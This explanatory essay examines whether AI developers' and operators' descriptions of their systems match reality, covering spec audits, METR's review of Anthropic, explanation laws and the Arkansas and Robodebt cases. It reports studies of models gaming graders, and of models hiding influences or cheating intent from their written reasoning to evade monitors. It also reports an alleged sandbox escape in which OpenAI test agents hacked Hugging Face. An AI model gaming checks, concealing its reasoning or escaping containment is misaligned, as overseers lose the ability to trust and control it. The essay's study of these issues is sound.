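Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests where all five models were flagged, because if five very different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could satisfy them. In these cases, they found rules that contradicted each other. For example, the specification told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold information that could be dangerous. When a researcher asks about a hazardous subject, the response breaks one rule or the other.

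This inference is weaker when the models agree. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a violation because, under the specification, models could present any point on a spectrum of opinion and were even supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company. But they were also supposed to be factually accurate, so OpenAI could say they had followed the more important rule. Models from one company also share training methods, so they might all break a clear rule for the same reason.

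The models used as judges also disagreed about whether responses met the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. They agreed on 72% of responses, compared with about 51% expected from flagging at random at those rates. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 rated the response acceptable because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it for what it left out.

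The size of the measured gap depends heavily on who interprets the rules. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models were at fault 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. I think this makes single adherence scores a poor basis for deciding whether a developer kept its word. An auditor would do better to report violations separately for the rules that careful readers interpret the same way. The developer needs to clarify the other rules before anyone can hold it to them.

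### An outside check of a risk report

Anyone with access to a model can test it against a specification, but most of the evidence for a risk report is inside the company. According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave investors the same message. Faster research leaves less time to find problems in one model before the company builds the next, and Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

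METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

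In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

The public statement may well have been true, but it was incomplete by the standard of faithfulness used so far. A reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and would probably have been more worried to learn that the figure was 1.97 and the company wasn't sure. Only someone who had seen the private version could have noticed the difference.

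METR published an estimate on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. This doesn't refute the August statement, which covered an earlier month and only the effect of AI. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is less than double.

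The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outside checks can also lose detail when others summarize them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

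METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training metrics, computing use, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it had free access to Anthropic's models and used them for the work.

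Readers of the assessment saw much less than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

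Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could use a detailed account of what speeds up research. But the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer and was willing to criticize the company. The improvement would be larger if a second evaluator could see the same evidence.

The terms of such reviews vary, so readers need to check them before relying on a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part of the August report about models pursuing goals that Anthropic did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of *Summary of METR's predeployment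 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, which also appeared in that model's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

Reviews can also lead a developer to revise its account. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review together with an updated one that considered changes Anthropic planned to make.

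### Explanations of single decisions

People who receive a decision often want to know why the model made it. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a person or another program produces after the decision, without reading it directly from the model's calculation. One common method is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one and present the simple model's rule as the reason. Fidelity is how closely the simple model imitates the original, usually measured as the share of cases in which both give the same result.

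Suppose the housing office replaces its program with a learned model that uses hundreds of inputs, and an analyst finds that a rule about income and savings predicts 90% of the model's decisions. If the office decides 50,000 applications a year, the rule would mispredict 5,000 of them. Even where the rule predicts correctly, the model might be using something else that is correlated with income, such as the applicant's district.

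Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explanations of complicated models must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would compute the same thing, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation gives some people a false account of the decision made about them. Rudin concluded that for serious decisions, operators should use models simple enough for people to read. In her view, these are often about as accurate as complicated models when the data consist of meaningful categories like income or age.

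Rudin's argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true without replacing the model, because the office can rerun the case with a different income and report the result. That result isn't a full account of the refusal, though. Her remedy of using readable models is also hard to apply to chatbots, because nobody has built one that can hold a general conversation as well as the large models can.

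Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that an explanation doesn't have to reveal the system's own process. People explain their actions without describing their neurons, and often work out the explanation afterwards, so she considers it a double standard to ask more of machines. In her view, an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or ask for more, even though it usually contains different information from what the machine used.

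I agree that a tenant doesn't need to see the model's calculations, but to contest a refusal, they need to know which facts made the difference. A letter that cites income when the model's decision depended on savings doesn't help, however easy it is to understand. When a human official gives a false reason, people can cross-examine the official and look for other evidence of their motives, which partly justifies the double standard.

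### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this reasoning can help the model reach its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer. If it is faithful, people can read it to find out why the model answered as it did.

Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), tested whether language models explain their answers accurately. They added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the questions, which in one set-up lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 36 percentage points. The model typically wrote a plausible argument for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

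*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model answered B without the hint and C when the hint pointed to C, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

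"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested models with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, or an answer hidden in the question's data. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For a hint that presented the answer as the product of unauthorized access to a computer system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out a hint it had used than when it acknowledged one, so the omissions were not made to save space.

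Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A hint planted by researchers is an unusual influence, so these rates may not apply to ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), used no hints. They asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then asked the same question with the rivers reversed. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument could not have been the real reason. The rate of such patterns ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test catches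 only contradictions, so it would miss a model that is consistently influenced by something it doesn't mention.

### Why imperfect reasoning is still useful

If a model's reasoning mentions a hint, that is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, but a reader can conclude very little about a single answer when the reasoning doesn't mention one. Reading the reasoning behind many answers gives a better chance of detecting the influence. At Claude's 25% rate of mentioning hints, and if the cases are independent, there is a 94% chance that the reasoning for at least one of ten affected answers will mention the hint. At a rate of 2%, like that for the grading flaws, the chance is only 18%, and a reader would need about 150 affected answers for a 95% chance.

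A model's written reasoning also seems to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer. A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that took several steps to work out, and the models nearly always wrote out how they had used them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). This is encouraging because a complicated plan to deceive people would probably also take several steps, though a more capable model might do more of them without writing them down.

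Monitoring a model works better with access to its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when given the reasoning and 60% when given only the actions. Later that year, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compared many models and tasks and found that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to predict.

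Developers can easily make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that trains its models to produce reassuring reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less accurate. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, partly because several companies show users only a summary of the reasoning. However, before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let METR see the model's reasoning for ten business days.

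## What does the law require, and what happens when a description is false?

Anthropic let METR see its models' reasoning voluntarily, but laws require operators to make some disclosures. Depending on the law, an operator may have to explain a decision to the person affected, prepare documentation for regulators, publish a safety plan or give a general notice. Other laws only forbid deception. Few laws require anyone to check whether the description matches the system.

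### Explanations for the person affected

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and public bodies that handle personal data. Articles 13 and 14 require them to tell people if they will use their data for automated decisions, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People can also ask for this information later under Article 15. Article 22 restricts such decisions. When an organization makes one under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

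These rights concern decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made it harder for operators to avoid these rights by having a clerk approve every result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on a German credit score, the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So the dispute over how closely Cnaf's inspectors follow their list may have legal consequences too.

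The most important case on false explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

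The score CK received could hardly be the one that had lost her the contract. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the information was false. It asked the Court of Justice whether people have a right to enough information to check an explanation, since otherwise an operator could give a false one.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If Dun & Bradstreet had used one profile to assess her and sent her another, it had to explain why the results differed. It could not just send her a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Loi and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual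 explanation, too weak to justify a system.

The judgment makes a false explanation unlawful but does not give CK a way to detect one. An expert in Vienna had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give her the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have recalculated her own score and checked whether the rule fitted other people's. The Court of Justice did not require this. CK noticed the problem only because the false score was so favourable. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a mediocre score with a wrong explanation, she would probably have believed both.

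An operator that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and may have to compensate the person affected. Actual fines have been far smaller. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its program had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit rating. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar refusals. The authorities fined both companies for explaining too little. An authority can establish that by reading what the company told the customer, but to punish a false explanation it would have to find out how the program worked.

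### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not say more without revealing a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The weights used in a credit score could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data whenever that access would endanger a company's secrets.

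The Court of Justice rejected that general exclusion. An operator that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the operator's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Spain's Supreme Court weighed interests in a similar way in the BOSCO case, though the secret there belonged to a ministry.

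This is a reasonable compromise, but CK may still have to argue about a document that she has never read. When companies sue each other over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets the judge restrict access to the evidence, but the judge must let at least one person from each side see it, along with their lawyers. The judgment does not guarantee CK the same access. If she is refused it, her protection depends on an official who has the time to examine the formula and the skill to notice that it doesn't produce her score.

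The case also moved slowly. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, the Court of Justice explained what the company should have told her.

### Files for regulators

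The EU's AI Act requires a much fuller description, but mostly for officials. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on public benefits, creditworthiness or job applications. Before a provider, usually the vendor, puts such a system on the market, it must write a technical file covering the system's purpose, version, logic, main design choices, training data and test results, and what the system optimizes for. The provider must keep the file up to date and show it to the authorities on request.

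The public sees a shorter description in an EU database, where providers register each system with a summary of the data it uses and how it works. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot read, so the public would probably not see an entry for a European version of ICE's ELITE tool.

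None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the EU published the amendment on 24 July, only days before the original deadline. The European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when companies could be ready. As *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the negotiators chose fixed dates instead:

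- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that decides on benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most providers of stand-alone systems will check their own work and sign a declaration that the system complies. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor. National authorities have strong powers to investigate a system, but they decide whether to use them. They can test the system, and can demand the source code if the documents and other tests have not settled whether it complies.

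A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover. If it breaks the main duties, for example by having no proper technical file, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. For large companies, the limit in each case is whichever of the two amounts is higher.

These maximums may tempt a company to lie about a serious fault. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion has broken a main duty, and an authority asks about it. If the company answers honestly, it will pay up to €30 million. If it lies, it will pay nothing unless it is caught, when it will pay up to €40 million, since the authority could add €10 million for misleading it. For a company that expects the maximum fines and cares only about money, lying is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. If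 the authority halves the main fine for companies that cooperate, an honest company pays €15 million, and lying is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. The Act lets authorities take cooperation into account, and this example suggests they should do so generously.

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission can do its own evaluation of a model and fine providers that mislead it.

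### Bans on deceptive statements

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to describe their automated systems. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including through descriptions they publish voluntarily.

Suppose a company sells landlords a score for prospective tenants, and its website says that the score ignores applicants' addresses. The company didn't have to say this. But if the score does use addresses, the FTC can bring a case by showing that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. The company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim at the time it makes the claim, so it can break the law by advertising an accuracy rate that it never measured.

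The FTC has used this power against several descriptions of AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that the software had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing had found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text.

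Neither company paid a fine. Both accepted orders not to make such claims without evidence, and a company that breaks an order of this kind can owe more than $50,000 per violation. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", did pay $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot's answers were as good as a lawyer's. Because the penalty for a first false statement is often so small, bad publicity is probably the main deterrent.

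A company can avoid this risk by saying less. A rival scoring company that also uses addresses but publishes nothing about them treats tenants the same way without making a false statement. A lawyer might well advise the first company to replace its sentence about addresses with "we are committed to fairness", which is too vague to disprove. Bans on deception therefore work best alongside a duty to publish specific facts.

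FTC cases also depend on the commission's priorities. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentioned reports in October 2026 that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. States have similar laws and have been more active against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and by mid-November at least eight states had cases against it over harm to ChatGPT users.

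### California's case against OpenAI

The largest test of a developer's voluntary statements began with a cyberattack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), attorneys general from several states criticized OpenAI for not ensuring that the environment was isolated.

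California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state also says that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is suing under California's general law against unfair competition and under public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community.

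*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. It also said that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

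If the allegations are true, nobody outside OpenAI discovered that its assurances were false until its agents attacked another company. The state says that even after the attack, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. A court can settle that disagreement, but the Attorney General seems to have had trouble comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct, even with the legal power to demand documents.

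### Duties on frontier developers

California also has a law for the most advanced AI models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for preventing their models from causing catastrophes. They must also publish a report with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

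California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties, forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. A literally true statement could therefore break the law if it is misleading. The section also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks.

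Legislators weakened these rules before passing them. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes, including an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is sensible, because even careful estimates of catastrophic risk are often wrong. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a violation is less than a day's revenue for any large developer.

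Nobody routinely checks what developers say under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report serious risks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These reports can reveal a safeguard's failure only after it happens.

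The first public allegation of a breach came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for the ability.

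The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there has been no public outcome. OpenAI's reading of the rule may be what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But OpenAI wrote the rule, released a model that seemed to break it, and interpreted the rule in its own favour in the report published with the model. It would have been harder to accuse a developer with a vaguer framework of breaking its own rules.

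SB 53 therefore gives developers some of the same incentive to say little as the FTC's rules do. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the law, argues that penalties for false statements do more good than harm if developers must also say enough about catastrophic risk, and thinks SB 53 probably does require this, depending on how the state implements it. Developers may still redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can at least find out what they removed.

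New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue them for failing to report or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish yearly reports.

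Illinois has gone further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. Terms.Law (2026), a legal website, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, SB 315, and that its penalties match New York's. The audits will reveal more if auditors examine the models and safeguards, not only the paperwork. The outside auditors at New York's DNA laboratory missed the 97% rule because they never ran the software.

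These laws may be modest because stronger ones could not pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while bills close to existing industry practice had become law.

### A general notice in Australia

Australia will soon require much less detail from many more organizations. From 10 December 2026, its Privacy Act will require government agencies and most larger companies to mention automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something substantially and directly related to making it. According to Thomsons' *Opening the black box*, the program can be anything from a spreadsheet formula to a fully automated AI model. The housing office's income threshold would count, even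 though it is too simple for most American inventories.

Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what a policy must contain: the kinds of personal information the operator's programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people to make. Operators don't have to publish their rules, source code or trade secrets. The duty covers all decisions made from the date it takes effect, even if the operator set up the program years earlier, according to *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) from OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator.

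If the housing office were in Australia, it might write that it uses "financial and household information" to decide housing applications by computer. That sentence would be true even if the program compared the wrong kind of income with the threshold or applied a secret savings test. A tenant would learn that a program was involved, which is useful for an appeal, but would not learn enough to find either fault.

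The new duty requires policies to include certain information, but it does not require anyone to test whether that information is true. The regulator can investigate a policy that is missing or out of date. For companies, a false policy may also break Australia's consumer law, which bans misleading conduct in business. In 2022 a court ordered Google to pay A$60 million under that law for leading some Android users to believe that only one setting controlled whether it collected their location data, when another setting also allowed it. That penalty was far heavier than anything the FTC imposed on IntelliVision or Workado.

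### Which laws punish a false description?

The table compares what each law punishes and whether it requires anyone to test the system. "Missing" includes descriptions that leave out required information.

| Law | False description | Missing description | Must an outsider test the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | The same | No, though an authority or court may examine it |
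| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority | Up to €15 million or 3% | Only for some biometric systems and products |
| FTC's ban on deception | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it | Usually nothing | No, but the FTC may use test results as evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | The same | No |
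| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same | No, but a state office assesses developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for violations | The same | Yearly audit, which may or may not include tests |
| Australia's privacy policy duty (from 10 December 2026) | Mainly consumer law, for companies | Action by the privacy regulator | No |

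Most of these laws allow penalties for a false description, but an authority first has to discover that it is false. Missing descriptions are much easier to find. Even so, an operator that publishes nothing can escape punishment under New York City's Local Law 144, because operators decide privately whether the law covers them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file so many statements about the content they remove that researchers can check them against the platforms' other reports. Few of the laws in the table make this kind of check possible.

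Public agencies often face the weakest penalties. The GDPR and the AI Act both let EU countries decide whether to fine public authorities. In the US, the FTC polices businesses, and the laws on frontier models cover only their developers. A credit agency that gives an Austrian phone customer a false explanation can be fined millions of euros, but a city that gives a false explanation to a tenant it wrongly refused housing benefit may be exempt from fines.

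## Who answers when the description and the system differ?

A city that is exempt from fines may still have to answer to a court, a legislature or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints about government). Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an operator, and a forum, such as a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

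The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen can only publish criticism, leaving parliament to pressure a minister. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only providing information. By this definition, an operator that posts a description on its website and answers no questions about it has not been held accountable.

### What a false description does to each stage

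Suppose the housing office's program compares gross income with the €1,500 threshold, although the office says on its web page that it uses net income. A council committee reads the page, asks sensible questions, reasonably decides that the threshold is too low, and raises it to €1,600. The members believe they have helped a household with a net income of €1,550, but the program still refuses that household because its gross income is €1,900.

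A tenant with a net income of €1,400 appeals and sends in her payslips. If the clerk who handles the appeal types the same figures into the same program, the result will be another refusal. She needs to argue that the program is wrong, but the page gives her no reason to suspect an error.

The managers have read the same page, so they also believe that the program uses net income. When the committee questions them, they sincerely defend the page's description and mislead the committee. Ordinary accountability is based on the assumption that an actor knows what it did and may be reluctant to admit it, but an operator that bought its software may not know.

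Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a program advises an official, someone must explain both how the program reached its result and what the official did with it. She places responsibility for both on the people who supply the system and the people who adopt and use it.

### Home care in Arkansas

For about seventeen years, nurses employed by Arkansas's human services department decided how many hours of home care a disabled person should receive. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2017), the department collected answers to 286 questions, and the algorithm used them to place each person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed weekly allowance, and these ranged from 6 to 81 hours. Nurses could not move anyone to a different group.

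In December 2015 the department wrote to beneficiaries that their program was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Its formal notice of the new rules did not mention the formula, and neither did officials when they asked a legislative committee to approve the rules. The formula did appear in the proposed rule, inside a 242-page packet, but the letter gave beneficiaries no reason to look for it there.

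According to figures the beneficiaries' lawyers gave the court, 47% of people lost hours of care and 43% gained some. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing.

When people asked why, the nurses could only blame the computer. The explanation came out in a separate federal lawsuit. A lawyer for the beneficiaries asked Brant Fries, whose research network had designed the formula, to work out one woman's group from her answers. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her.

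A vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems, which reduced the hours of about 19% of beneficiaries. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly by cutting their hours. The vendor accepted blame for the coding error but said it had believed the version without diabetes, which New York also used, was the right one. Fries didn't consider that choice an error either, though he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better.

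So the nurses couldn't explain the results, the department didn't know the results were wrong, and the vendor thought its program was correct. Fries understood the formula but wasn't checking individual cases. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) concludes that without the lawsuit, beneficiaries would have had little chance to challenge the results. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

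Idaho had a similar formula, which it refused to reveal, calling it a trade secret. Some people's funding fell by as much as 42%. They could appeal, but a lawyer who represented them told The Markup that the officials hearing appeals would say they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. In Bovens's terms, the actor had to appear before a forum that could not question it.

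The Arkansas courts held the state to account, though mainly for how it announced the formula. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the department had probably failed to give proper notice of the formula. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted an emergency rule with the same method, which the Supreme Court later found was properly made, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). An agency can fix a defective notice by issuing a better one, without changing the hours.

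Other states have since adopted tools from the same research network, interRAI. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities lost funding for daily care after Nebraska began using one, and that Ohio and Indiana are introducing it. A Nebraskan has sued for an objective, lawful assessment process, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

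### What officials said about Robodebt

Nobody in the Arkansas litigation had to prove that officials lied, but in Australia investigators found that two officials had deliberately misled colleagues or an overseer.

From 2015, Australia's human services department ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the department divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. It then demanded repayment from people who couldn't account for the difference.

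Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly and assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. She would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, and would need old payslips to prove otherwise. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

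The scheme needed approval from a Cabinet committee. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the proposal the committee approved in March 2015 did not disclose the averaging. The proposal also omitted advice from the social services department, which was responsible for benefits policy, that using averaging this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager in the human services department, had intentionally misled social services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

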